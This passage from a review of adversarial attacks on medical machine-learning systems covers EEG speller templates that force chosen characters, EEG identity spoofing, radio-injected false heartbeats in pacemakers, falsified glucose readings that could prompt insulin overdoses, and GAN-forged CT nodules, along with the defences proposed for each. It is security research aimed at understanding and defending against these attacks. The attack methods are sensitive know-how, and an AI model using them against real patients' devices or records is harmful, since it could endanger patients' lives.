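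Defenders also use smooth perturbations. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, design a more robust ECG model to withstand them, and *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) adds perturbed versions of borderline ECGs to the training data for children with congenital heart disease. Outside diagnosis, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system using adversarial optimization*, use the technique to attack devices that authenticate users by their heartbeat.

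*ConformalShift* (August 2026) attacks a monitor that runs on top of a fixed ECG classifier and adjusts its decision rule as verified diagnoses come back. The attacker changes only the order in which these genuine cases reach the monitor, which can change its decisions even though the signals, labels and diagnoses stay the same. The attack budget limits how far a case may move in the queue rather than how much the voltage may change, and there is no altered trace for a cardiologist to find. Because the classifier's inputs are unchanged, this attack falls outside test-time input manipulation as defined here. It partly resembles poisoning, because the attacker works through the data from which the monitor continues to learn.

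## Altered EEG in spelling devices and identity checks

Most of the ECG attacks changed a finished recording. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into computer commands as the signals arrive, which limits what an attacker can do. One kind of BCI, the speller, lets a person type without moving by working out from the EEG which character they are looking at. For some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, a speller may be the only way left to communicate.

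Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked two common kinds of speller. They tried to make both spellers type a character the attacker chose, whatever the user was looking at.

### How the two spellers choose a character

The P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters. Its rows and columns light up one at a time in random order while the user stares at one character. When the row or column containing that character lights up, the user's brain produces a positive bump in voltage, called the P300, about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. A classifier uses the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each flash to estimate whether a P300 occurred. The speller then types the character where the highest-scoring row and column cross. Single responses are noisy, so the device can repeat the full set of 12 flashes up to 15 times, for a maximum of 31.5 seconds per character.

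The other speller uses the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). All 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 Hz. Looking at a character makes the user's EEG oscillate at that character's rate. The speller compares about 1.25 seconds of EEG with sine waves at each of the 40 rates and types the character whose rate matches best.

Both spellers in the study used classical pipelines rather than deep networks. The P300 classifier filtered the channels, measured how they varied together, and passed the result to logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The SSVEP speller used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the mix of channels that best matches a reference signal. Zhang and colleagues write that such pipelines dominate practical spellers.

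### A change prepared before the signal arrives

In the usual formula for an adversarial example, the attacker already has the recording x and can compute a change d to fit it. This doesn't work with a live signal, because by the time the attacker has the whole segment, the classifier has it too. Zhang and colleagues call this the problem of causality and compare it to attacking a voice command, where an attacker who must record the whole command before designing the change is too late to add it.

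They solved this by computing a fixed template in advance and adding it to new EEG as soon as the relevant period began. The template is a universal perturbation, like the waveform that Jia and Liao added to every ECG, but it forces one chosen output rather than just any wrong one.

To build the P300 template, the researchers computed the gradient towards the answer "P300 present" for every training segment without a P300. They scaled these gradients to equal size, added them up, and kept only the first 350 milliseconds and the frequencies from 0.1 to 15 Hz. Adding up gradients makes sense if the classifier's decision boundary is flat, and the method worked even though this boundary isn't quite flat.

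The attacker adds the template each time the row or column of the character they want flashes, so they need to know exactly when each flash occurs. In one example, the user looks at "7" and the attacker wants "Z", so the attacker adds the template after each flash of the fifth row and the second column. The user's brain still responds to the row and column of "7", but the classifier scores the row and column of "Z" higher.

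For the SSVEP speller, the researchers built 40 templates for each user, one per character, from the first of the user's six recording blocks. They tested the templates on the other five.

Using training data in this way is not data poisoning. The attacker reads the data but changes nothing in it, so the classifier stays the same. In a threat model, this access belongs under the attacker's knowledge, not under control of the training data. The SSVEP speller makes the difference especially clear. It compares EEG with fixed sine waves and learns nothing from earlier recordings, so a poisoner would have nothing to corrupt. (EEG backdoors, by contrast, do require changes to training data.)

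### What happened to the P300 speller

The main P300 experiment used public recordings from two people, with 100 test characters each. The table gives the share of characters typed under each condition.

| Subject and repeats | User's character, clean EEG | User's character, Gaussian noise | User's character, under attack | Attacker's character, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 repeats | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.072 | 0.825 |
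| A, 15 repeats | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.040 | 0.950 |
| B, 5 repeats | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.107 | 0.713 |
| B, 15 repeats | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.049 | 0.907 |

For subject A at 15 repeats, the attack reduced spelling accuracy from 0.91 to 0.040, and the attacker's character appeared at a rate of 0.950. Gaussian noise of equal energy left accuracy at 0.92, as expected when random changes mostly cancel out. Subject B's results were similar.

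The 0.040 is close to the lowest figure possible, because it averages over all 36 characters the attacker might want, and one of those is always the character the user wanted. Even a perfect attack would therefore leave the user "correct" 1/36 of the time, or about 0.028.

Repeating the flashes, which is meant to make the speller more reliable, also made the attack more reliable. Background noise varies between repeats and tends to average out, while the template stays the same. With only 5 repeats, the attacker could already choose subject A's characters more accurately (0.825) than subject A could without an attack (0.64).

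Two people are a small sample, although Zhang and colleagues report that the same experiments also succeeded on recordings from eight people with ALS. A more important limit is that the team added the templates to stored recordings, so no user could react to the wrong letters. They expect most users would stop using a speller that kept making mistakes. A patient with no other means of communication might be unable to tell anyone that the words were wrong. If the patient stopped responding instead, doctors could conclude that the patient was unable to communicate.

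### What 25.9 decibels means

Zhang and colleagues report the size of the change as a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), which compares the power of the clean signal with the power of the added change:

SPR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / change power), in decibels (dB).

For subject A at 15 repeats, the SPR over the whole trial was 25.9 dB, which is a power ratio of 10^(25.9/10), or about 389. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the amplitude ratio is the square root of 389, or about 19.7. The change was therefore about 5% of the signal's amplitude.

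That figure includes time when the attacker added nothing. One round of 12 flashes lasts 2,100 milliseconds, and the template is present for two periods of 350 milliseconds, a third of the time. Within those periods the SPR was 21.0 dB, or about 9% of the amplitude. The whole-trial figure alone could therefore make the change seem about half as large as it was while the template was present. For subject B, the SPR was 30.5 dB over the trial and 25.6 dB within the periods, or about 3% and 5% of the amplitude.

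A higher SPR means a smaller change, whereas a higher perturbation budget allows a larger one. SPR is also an average, so it does not limit the change to any single sample, as an L-infinity budget would. It does not measure harm either, since the Gaussian noise in the experiment had the same SPR as the template within the attacked periods but had almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the EEG before and after the attack, along with averaged responses, frequency content and scalp maps, to show that the change was hard to see. They found the plots almost indistinguishable. This is weaker evidence than a blinded test like the one the cardiologists took in the ECGadv study. That weakness may matter less here, since a speller's EEG goes straight to a program, and the user is more likely to notice a wrong letter than an odd trace.

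### The flicker speller and its exceptions

The SSVEP dataset covered 35 people, and Zhang and colleagues tested the eight for whom the speller worked best. For six of them, the speller produced the attacker's chosen character at rates from 0.75 to 1.00. The effect was clearest for subject 26, whose rate of correct spelling fell from 0.90 to 0.03 while the attacker succeeded every time. The changes to the EEG had signal-to-perturbation ratios (SPRs) of around 25 dB.

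The other two people were harder to attack. The attacker's character appeared 58% of the time for subject 3 and 17% for subject 25, who could still spell correctly 78% of the time. The paper attributes this to individual differences, which mostly restates the result. An average over the eight people would hide that the same method nearly always worked on some of them and mostly failed on one.

This speller is also a partial exception to the claim that random noise does little. Gaussian noise barely affected it, but adding a sine wave of comparable energy at a randomly chosen one of the 40 flicker rates lowered average accuracy over the eight people from about 0.87 to 0.68. For subject 34, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.48. The sine wave has exactly the form that the classifier detects, and only its rate and timing are random.

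The computed templates seem to exploit the same weakness more efficiently. When magnified, the template for the 13 Hz character matched the timing of a 13 Hz sine wave. In effect, the attacker added a faint version of the brain response that their chosen character would have produced. Average accuracy under the templates was about 0.22, so optimising them still mattered a good deal.

Zhang and colleagues name two limits on their attacks. The attacker needs some EEG from the particular user and model, and the attacks work best when the attacker knows the exact timing of the stimulus. The SSVEP templates tolerated delays fairly well, but the P300 attack weakened quickly as its template became misaligned with the flashes.

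### The module between preprocessing and classifier

An attacker needs somewhere to add the template. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, had earlier assumed that an attacker could insert a "jamming module" between the preprocessing, which filters and scales the EEG, and the classifier. They argue that this is possible because many BCIs send preprocessed EEG to a computer, a phone or the cloud. The attacker could attach the module to the headset's transmitter or to the receiver.

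This is a strong assumption about the attacker's capabilities, because the module must read the signal, change it, and pass it on in the format and scale the classifier expects. The module sits after preprocessing, so the preprocessing filters cannot remove the change.

The module could also be part of the EEG device's firmware, its built-in software. In their survey of neurotechnology security, *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe how someone could replace a device's firmware during manufacture, distribution or a routine update. A person with brief physical access could also overwrite it. Encrypting the wireless link would not help if the firmware altered the EEG before transmission, because the samples would already be wrong when they were sent.

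Zhang and Wu also dealt with a difficulty that Miller and colleagues raised, that an interceptor may not know the correct label. The fast gradient sign method normally needs this label. Zhang and Wu replaced it with the model's own prediction, which is the same thing whenever the model is right. They tested the method on three convolutional networks and three kinds of EEG task. One was detecting P300 responses with EEGNet, a small network with about 1,000 parameters:

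- With full knowledge of the network, the attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 19%. Random changes of the same size left it at 82%.
- With the training data but not the architecture, the attacker had to train a substitute network. Accuracy fell to 28% when the attacker used one of the other two architectures, but only to 68% with the other.
- With neither, the attacker played the part of a customer who buys the system, records their own EEG and trains a substitute on the system's answers. In this test, which used a different split of the data, accuracy fell from 76% to between 40% and 52%.

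The attacker's guess about the architecture therefore mattered a lot, even with the same training data in hand.

Each of these changes depends on a complete segment of EEG, one second long in the P300 task, so the causality objection applies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks cannot work in real applications. That may be too strong, because a module that relays the signal could hold each segment for a second, alter it and send it on, though a system that matches EEG to flash times might detect the delay. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIS* (2019) avoids the wait by using fixed perturbations against the same kind of network.

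An attack's success also depends on the form in which the classifier receives the EEG. *Perturbing BEAMs* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) attacked networks that diagnose epilepsy, some of which read maps of electrical power across the scalp instead of raw voltages. Changes computed on the maps and converted back into EEG succeeded up to 80% of the time against networks that read maps, but at most 1% of the time against networks that read raw EEG. A modified attack reached 80% and 64%, respectively. A success rate for "altered EEG" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the signal is then processed.

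Zhang and Wu tested changes computed on the three networks against a classical P300 pipeline. The pipeline's accuracy fell from about 96% to between 72% and 87%, depending on which network was used to compute the changes, while the networks' own accuracy fell to between 4% and 13%. They warned that a different attack might still defeat classical methods. The speller study confirmed this a year later, when it computed the template directly on a close relative of that pipeline and reduced correct spelling to almost nothing.

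### Passing an EEG identity check

EEG differs enough between people that some researchers have proposed using it to log in. In a September 2026 preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley tested whether an attacker with a stolen recording could pass an EEG identity check as someone else.

In their system, each user enrols by providing EEG, from which the system builds a template of how the channels vary together. This template is a stored profile of a person, unlike the attack templates above. Someone who later claims to be that user submits new EEG, and the system accepts it if it is similar enough to the template. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that the system should wrongly reject about 10% of genuine attempts.

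The attacker has an EEG recording from somebody, who need not be the target or even a user of the system, and submits altered versions of it under the target's name. The attack is decision-based because the attacker learns only whether the system accepted each attempt.

An algorithm chose among eight kinds of alteration over 1,000 rounds per session, including adding noise, shuffling segments in time, mixing one channel into another and blending in a second recording. The algorithm was a multi-armed bandit, which tries every option and gradually favours those that bring the highest reward. Acceptance made up 70% of the reward, and keeping the change small made up the rest.

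The paper describes this attacker as needing no knowledge of the system. The algorithm needs none, but the researchers chose the eight alterations to target different properties of the features the system used, so a real attacker who didn't know those features might choose worse alterations. The attacker also needs a recording with the same number and layout of electrodes.

#### Results by recording condition

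In two of the six public datasets, people watched rapidly flashing images or letters and waited for a target. In two others they rested, and in the remaining two they imagined moving a hand. The researchers tested rest with eyes open and rest with eyes closed separately, which makes eight tests in all. The table shows how often the system accepted an impostor, first with an unaltered recording and then with the bandit's alterations, for three methods of comparing EEG with the enrolled user's.

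| Recording condition | Unaltered, nearest-centroid | Altered, nearest-centroid | Altered, naive Bayes | Altered, linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing faces | 10.3% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Flashing letters | 11.1% | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Rest, eyes open (first dataset) | 81.8% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 75.4% |
| Rest, eyes closed (first dataset) | 81.2% | 76.0% | 57.5% | 74.0% |
| Rest, eyes open (second dataset) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
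| Rest, eyes closed (second dataset) | 84.2% | 78.8% | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| Imagined movement (first dataset) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Imagined movement (second dataset) | 7.4% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The high success rates at rest are misleading on their own, because the system already accepted 81% to 90% of unaltered impostor recordings and altering them made acceptance slightly less likely. The bandit could not leave a recording unaltered, which would have been the better choice for an attacker. Tapal and Bagley treat the result as a failure of resting EEG as a credential rather than a success for their attack. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem, since both error rates were still between 35% and 49% when they set it to make wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally common.

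The bandit attack raised acceptance only in the flashing-image condition, by 3 and 5 percentage points, and had no effect in the imagined-movement condition. The gains are small and not very stable. A second run on the letter dataset with the same settings but a different random seed gave an acceptance rate of 12.6% instead of 16.2%, which would reduce the gain to about 1.5 points.

#### Results by signature method

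A nearest-centroid classifier compares a recording with the average of the user's enrolled recordings. Naive Bayes models each feature separately, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary between the user and everyone else. All three accepted most altered recordings made at rest, which suggests that the problem comes more from resting EEG or the features than from the classifier.

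On flashing images, naive Bayes rejected 79% of genuine attempts with faces and 52% with letters. Its near-zero figures there are therefore weak evidence of resistance, since a method that rejects most genuine attempts will also reject most impostors.

The SVM's low attack success rates on flashing images depend on the attacker, and testing with the bandit alone would have made it look far safer than it was. Tapal and Bagley also tried two neural networks that generate alterations. One used only the system's accept-or-reject answers, and the other used enrolment data to train a substitute for the system. On flashing images, both did worse than the bandit against nearest-centroid, but they passed the SVM about 19% to 20% of the time, compared with 1% for the bandit.

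The choice of features also affects how often the system accepts impostors. The main system takes the logarithm of the channels' covariance matrix, and it accepted none of the unaltered impostor recordings in the first imagined-movement dataset. Without the logarithm it accepted 81%, and with only the power in each frequency band as features it accepted 74%. All three kinds of feature performed poorly on recordings made at rest.

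Even the good results for imagined movement come from enrolling and testing people in the same session. In the one imagined-movement dataset with two sessions, enrolling people in the first and testing them in the second raised the equal error rate from 7.6% to 35.4%. The system still accepted about 5% of altered recordings, so the drift between sessions hurt genuine users more than it helped this attacker.

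#### Recordings from a different task

Tapal and Bagley also tested the systems with strangers' recordings from a different condition than the one each system was built for. Resting-state systems accepted these recordings 46% of the time on average, while imagined-movement systems accepted none.

The paper describes these recordings as unmodified, but the researchers had filtered them where necessary and rescaled them to match the amplitude of the enrolled EEG. Without the rescaling, acceptance at rest fell to zero. Any attacker able to submit a file could probably rescale it, but rescaling is still a deliberate change to the input. The claim that any compatible EEG recording is enough holds only if the recording is rescaled.

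### Spoofing or adversarial example

Tapal and Bagley call their attack spoofing and impersonation. These words describe the attacker's goal, while "adversarial example" describes the effect of an alteration on the model's answer. An input can be both a spoof and an adversarial example, as some but not all of the inputs in this study were.

When an attacker tries to pass an EEG identity check as someone else, the correct answer is always "impostor". If the system rejects a recording of somebody watching flashing letters but accepts it after the attacker adds a little noise, the model's answer has changed even though the correct answer is still "impostor". The altered recording is therefore an adversarial example as well as a spoof.

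Most of the successes at rest are ordinary false acceptances, which the condition f(x) = y rules out. The system would usually have accepted the recording without the alteration, so the alteration did not cause the error.

Tapal and Bagley list replaying a recording of the target's EEG as a separate type of attack, but did not test it. A system that accepts the replay correctly identifies whose brain produced the signal but is wrong if the check is meant to show that the person is present. No classifier could detect this from an exact copy of a valid signal alone. Like the swapped ECG, this is not an adversarial example, and "spoofing" or "replay" describes it better.

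With an ECG, a small limit on the size of the change is supposed to ensure that the altered trace still shows the same disease. EEG spellers and identity checks don't need a limit for this purpose, because the correct answer depends on which character the user meant to type or who the person is, and changing the recording alters neither. A limit can still make an attack harder to notice.

This matters for the two neural networks that passed the SVM. Their successful changes were 32% to 48% as large as the original signal (an SPR of roughly 10 to 6 dB), far larger than any change in the speller study. These changes would not meet a definition that required them to be slight, but the system still accepted the wrong person.

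## False signals from the sensor, the wireless link and the image archive

A replayed EEG recording can pass an identity check even though the classifier correctly identifies whose brain produced it. Other attacks similarly change what a system measures or stores, so that a sound classifier reaches the wrong conclusion about the patient. Researchers have tried this with radio interference at a heart sensor, false glucose readings on a wireless link, and edited CT scans. In each case, it matters whether the alteration changes the input's correct label, whether the altered input would also fool an expert, and whether a more robust classifier would help.

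### Interference in place of a heartbeat

The leads of a heart monitor can act as antennas, so radio waves induce small voltages in them. The heart's signal is only about a millivolt, so a small false voltage can mask it. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) measured how far an attacker could exploit this. Their attacker knows the device's make and model and can transmit from nearby, but cannot see the patient's heart signal and needs no access to the device's software.

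If s(t) is the real signal at time t and m(t) is the injected one, the sensor passes on

s(t) + m(t) ≈ m(t),

because the attacker makes m(t) much larger than s(t). In the attack on the P300 speller, by contrast, the added change was only about 5% of the signal's amplitude.

In one test, the researchers connected an external ECG machine to a patient simulator that produced ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. They then transmitted a signal that imitated a regular heartbeat. Within about two minutes, false peaks appeared on the printout and the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. The setup favored the attacker because two of the leads were unconnected and lay within 5 cm of the antenna. The false peaks appeared in one lead, so a clinician reading the whole printout might have doubted the reported pulse, but the researchers did not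 test this.

Foo Kune and colleagues also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. These devices send a small pulse to the heart when they detect no heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can stop the pacing that a patient needs. A defibrillator also delivers a strong shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The table shows the greatest distance at which a false heartbeat stopped the pacing.

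| Condition | Devices tested | Greatest distance (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Open air | 4 | 0.68 to 1.57 m |
| Device and leads in salt water | 4 | No effect |
| Only the lead tips in salt water | 2 | 0.03 and 0.05 m |
| Implanted in a synthetic body | 1 | 0.08 m |

The open-air figures describe no real patient, because a working implant has its leads inside the body. One defibrillator went through all four conditions, and its distance fell from 1.57 m in open air to 8 cm in the synthetic body, about a twentieth. (That last figure comes from only two trials, and it doesn't match the paper's abstract, which gives the range in body-like conditions as under 5 cm.)

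The gap arises because the lead contains two conductors and the implant measures the voltage between them. In salt water, the interference affected both conductors almost equally, so most of it cancelled out. A stronger transmitter could make up for some of the loss, so the distances are not fixed limits. Even so, Foo Kune and colleagues did not believe that their results revealed an urgent public health risk.

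To trigger a shock, the researchers transmitted a recording of a real episode of ventricular fibrillation. One of the three defibrillators delivered a shock in open air but did not respond in salt water. A cardiologist who saw only the injected signal would presumably also have identified fibrillation, since the recording was a real one from another person. As far as the study describes, none of these devices used a learned classifier, but a more robust classifier would not help here, just as it would not help against a swapped ECG.

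The proposed defences therefore rely mostly on information from outside the heart signal. Shielding keeps interference out. Coating a webcam with a conducting layer reduced the injected signal by more than 40 dB, despite large holes in the coating, so an attacker would need 10,000 times the power. A separate antenna can also measure the interference around a device, and an adaptive filter can use that measurement to estimate the false part of the signal and subtract it. In a test, the filter's error was large when the attack began but shrank quickly.

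An implant can also test for false signals by stimulating the heart and measuring the response. Heart muscle cannot contract again for a short time after a beat, so a weak pulse sent immediately after a real beat should produce no response. If another peak follows, either the earlier beat was false or interference is still reaching the lead. The device could then disregard its sensor and pace at a fixed rate. Foo Kune and colleagues tried this check only in a computer model of the heart and called for more medical research.

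An attacker can also target a device's processor directly with electromagnetic pulses. Bagley and colleagues describe how a pulse from close range can make a device skip instructions or fail a security check. In *Ghost Talk*, by contrast, the processor works normally but receives a false measurement.

### What survives the filters

In the external ECG test, high-frequency interference induced more than 10 mV in the leads, about ten times the heart's own signal. The electronics removed it, and none appeared in the machine's output.

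This matters for most of the ECG and EEG attacks described earlier, in which the researchers added a change to a stored array of numbers. Write x for the raw signal at the electrodes and T for everything that happens to it before it reaches the classifier f, such as filtering, digitising and normalising. An experiment on the stored array adds a change d after all this and tests

f(T(x) + d).

An attacker at the electrodes adds a change c before it, and the classifier returns

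f(T(x + c)).

For an ideal linear filter, T(x + c) = T(x) + T(c), so the two attacks give the classifier the same input only if T(c) = d.

For some changes, no such c exists. At 300 samples per second, a change that alternates up and down at every sample has a frequency of 150 Hz. The KardiaMobile files contain nothing above 40 Hz, so an attacker at the electrodes could not put that pattern into them. Plain PGD produces jagged changes with a lot of this alternation. A smooth change below 15 Hz, like the one Jia and Liao used, would have a better chance of reaching the file.

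Other changes could get through, but only if they were very large at the sensor. Suppose the electronics weaken part of a change by 40 dB, a factor of 100 in amplitude. To get even 0.01 mV of that part into the array, the attacker would have to add 1 mV at the electrodes, as much as the heart's own signal. Foo Kune and colleagues measured about 40 dB of attenuation in a pacemaker's first filter at the highest frequencies they report.

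If the software normalises each recording by its own range or variance, a large injected change also alters the scale of the rest of the recording, so the simple sum no longer holds.

Filters cannot remove interference in the same frequency range as the heart signal without removing the heartbeat too. An amplifier that is not perfectly linear can also turn high-frequency interference into a low-frequency signal before any filter acts on it. Foo Kune and colleagues used this effect to inject speech and music into consumer devices with microphones, many of which lacked filters, but judged that the effect would be difficult to use against the ECG machine.

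An attack that works on the classifier's input array may therefore fail at the sensor. A classifier that resists every small change to its array could also still produce a dangerous output when an attacker interferes with the sensor, because that attacker doesn't have to keep the change small.

### False glucose readings on the way to the app

An attacker who changes a measurement after the sensor has digitised it doesn't have to get past the sensor's filters. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of attack in a system that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. A sensor on the body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the readings to a phone by Bluetooth. A model in the cloud predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and an app uses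 the prediction to recommend a dose.

The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's glucose is low or normal, so that the app recommends too much insulin, which can be fatal. The attacker can change the sensor readings on the wireless link, but not the meals, doses and finger-prick measurements that the patient enters by hand. A compromised phone lets the attacker read those values and choose false readings that are consistent with them.

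The flaw that lets an attacker read from the phone and the flaw that lets them write to the wireless link may be in products from different manufacturers. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that someone who assessed each product separately would rate read access as a minor risk, even though it makes write access in another product more dangerous.

They describe the attack as black-box, but the attack software ranks candidate readings by their effect on the model's predictions, so a real attacker would need those predictions or a good substitute for the model.

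#### Effect on the predictions

The researchers used a published prediction model and public records from six people with type 1 diabetes, because the commercial algorithm that interested them is confidential. The experiment involved no patient, pump or commercial app. They required the false readings to lie between the threshold for high glucose and 499 mg/dL. That threshold is 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 mg/dL for one who ate two hours earlier.

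Before the attack, the model's typical error averaged about 18.3 mg/dL. The attack increased it, especially in the after-meal test, where the false readings had to be higher. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack turned up to 100% of normal fasting results and 97.9% of normal after-meal results into high ones for some patients, but only 67.4% and 44.2% for others.

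These changes were large. If the patient's true reading was 90 mg/dL, the attacker had to raise it by at least 39% in the fasting test and double it in the after-meal test. The 2024 study describes its perturbations as slight, which doesn't fit changes of this size. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is also working as it should, so the attack's failures are arguably more surprising than its successes. A doctor who had only the false readings would probably reach the same conclusion, although neither study reports testing this.

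A more robust model could do little about this without also becoming slower to react to real high glucose. Independent finger-prick readings would be more useful. The attacker in this threat model cannot change them, so a large disagreement between them and the sensor would be a warning. A rapid change in the sensor readings might be another, because the limits the researchers describe apply to each reading separately, not to how much glucose may rise in five minutes.

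#### Checks before and after the model

The 2025 paper leaves the prediction model alone and places an anomaly detector in front of it to flag suspicious readings. Its main idea is to train the detector only on the patients who are hardest to attack. To find them, Elnawawy and colleagues first simulate the attack and score the risk at each moment as

risk = severity × (prediction under attack − normal prediction)².

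The severity is 32 for an error that turns "normal" into "high" and 64 for one that turns "low" into "high". If the prediction moves from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the risk is 32 × 120², or 460,800. The researchers chose the severity values without access to specialists, so the scores are better for comparing patients than for measuring clinical harm.

Three of the 12 patients in this larger dataset were less vulnerable. Training on only these three instead of everyone increased recall, the share of false readings that the detector caught, by 27.5% for one simple detector and 16.8% for another, with little or no loss of precision. A more complex detector caught every false reading either way. However, the tests used the same attack that had guided the choice of patients, so they give little information about an attacker who knows the detector and designs readings to get past it.

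Another approach is to limit the harm a wrong prediction can cause. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an insulin system that restricts the doses a learned model can order. In a simulation with three virtual patients, the researchers replaced the model with an algorithm designed to give ten times the required insulin, and glucose stayed in range more than 70% of the time on average. They also attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and tampered with its software to add, drop and change commands, and their checks detected every manipulation.

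These tests covered a malicious algorithm and altered pump commands, not false readings. A dose limit could also reduce the harm from a false reading, but the limit may be wrong too if the system calculates it from the same readings.

### Nodules added to and removed from CT scans

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which also delivers them to radiologists. In *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the attacker can change a lung scan before a radiologist reads it, either in this archive or in transit to or from it. The attacker adds or removes nodules, small round growths that may be cancer.

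The researchers trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs), one to add nodules and one to remove them. ("Adversarial" refers to the training, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It is unrelated to adversarial examples.) Each GAN replaces a small block of the scan with generated tissue that fits its surroundings. The GANs learned from real scans, without using the output of the cancer-screening software that the study later tested. The attacker therefore must be able to alter the scan but needs no knowledge of that software.

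#### Radiologists who did not know

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. The researchers also ran the scans through screening software that had won a 2017 competition for diagnosing lung cancer. The table shows the number of wrong diagnoses.

| Scans | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Software |
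|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30) | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed (30) | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered, with cancer (10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unaltered, without cancer (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three radiologists and the software were all accurate on unaltered scans and almost always wrong on altered ones. The software did no better than the most experienced radiologist. According to the paper's introduction, the software misdiagnosed 100% of the patients whose scans were altered, but the detailed results show that the software still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans altered to remove it. In one failed removal, the attack had added so much noise that the area looked like a different kind of cancer.

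The radiologists thought that a third of the added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise around one removed nodule.

#### Radiologists who had been warned

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind, to search for fake and removed nodules. The warning helped them detect additions but helped much less with removals. The attack's success rate after the warning is 60% for added cancer and 87% for removed cancer in the introduction, but 70% and 90% in the results section. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, so 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 of the 15 readings of each kind. The 70% and 90% figures may count nodules instead of scans.

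Either way, the sample is small, with only three radiologists. The researchers argue that adding more would probably not change the results, because these three agreed closely with one another. But agreement among three people is weak evidence about radiologists in general, particularly those with decades of experience. The warned radiologists also suspected tampering where there was none and had little confidence in their answers. In a clinic, false suspicions like these would do harm, since real cancers are far more common than forged ones.

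A cruder method failed to fool one of the radiologists, who knew about the tampering. The researchers automatically pasted real nodules from other scans into ten healthy ones, and the radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Mirsky and colleagues say CT-GAN, by contrast, succeeds nearly every time, but that rate comes from radiologists who had not been warned. The fairer comparison is with CT-GAN's 60% to 70% success rate in the trial where radiologists were warned.

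#### What would protect the scan

Software that reports a convincing forged nodule has read the scan correctly, even though the patient is healthy. More robust software should report it too. Detecting the forgery is a separate task, and existing forensic tools may not transfer easily to CT scans. One method that looks for a camera's characteristic noise did not work on the altered scans without adaptation, because a CT scanner computes its images from X-ray measurements, which changes the noise.

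Mirsky and colleagues recommend protecting the file instead. In an authorised test at a hospital, they placed a device between a CT scanner and the archive, then scanned a medical dummy. The device could read the scan because the hospital's network carried the image data without effective encryption. The archive's supplier told them its hospital customers did not usually encrypt this traffic.

Encryption protects a scan in transit. For stored scans, the researchers consider a digital signature from the scanner the best way to detect changes. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but the researchers had not seen any hospital archive use them. A signature would also make no difference unless the radiologist's viewing software checked it.

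### Fooling the model and falsifying the measurement

*SAMD* (2026) describes a tool for finding security risks in medical devices that use machine learning, and it calls falsifying the devices' inputs "false data injection". The routes it lists for a glucose system include the phone, the network and electromagnetic interference with the meter. The term covers both *Ghost Talk* and the false glucose readings. Edits to a file that the system has already stored, such as a scan in an archive, are better called "record tampering".

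Like "spoofing", both terms can apply to an adversarial example, because they describe where the false information enters, not its effect on the model. If a slight edit to a stored CT scan changes the software's answer but no radiologist's diagnosis, the edit is record tampering and the scan is an adversarial example. Adding a convincing fake nodule is also record tampering, but, as with Jia and Liao's imitation heart attack, the scan is an adversarial example only if the patient's condition defines the correct label.

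| Term | Is an expert who gets the same input also fooled? | Does a more robust classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, judged by what the input shows | Usually not | Yes, against the kinds of change it can resist |
| False data injection | Often, if the data are plausible | Only if the false data are also an adversarial example |
| Record tampering | Depends on the edit | Only if the edited record is also an adversarial example |

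Published surveys do not always make this distinction. Chang and colleagues classify an attack called Jekyll as evasion. It transforms a chest X-ray or retinal image so that the image appears to show a disease the attacker chooses. "Evasion" fits if the aim is to get a wrong output from the model, but the category then includes both forged evidence and changes that leave the evidence intact, and little can be inferred about one from the success rate of the other.

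The distinction also affects which defence works. A digital signature from the scanner can reveal any later edit to the file, whether a fake nodule or an invisible change aimed at the software, but not interference at a sensor, because the device would sign the false measurement as genuine.

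## Attacks that touch both training and use

In the attacks described so far, the attacker left the trained classifier unchanged and altered its inputs. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data from which the classifier learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training and later alters a live input. The distinction between training attacks and test-time attacks also does not hold for models that keep learning after deployment, because each live input is then training data too.

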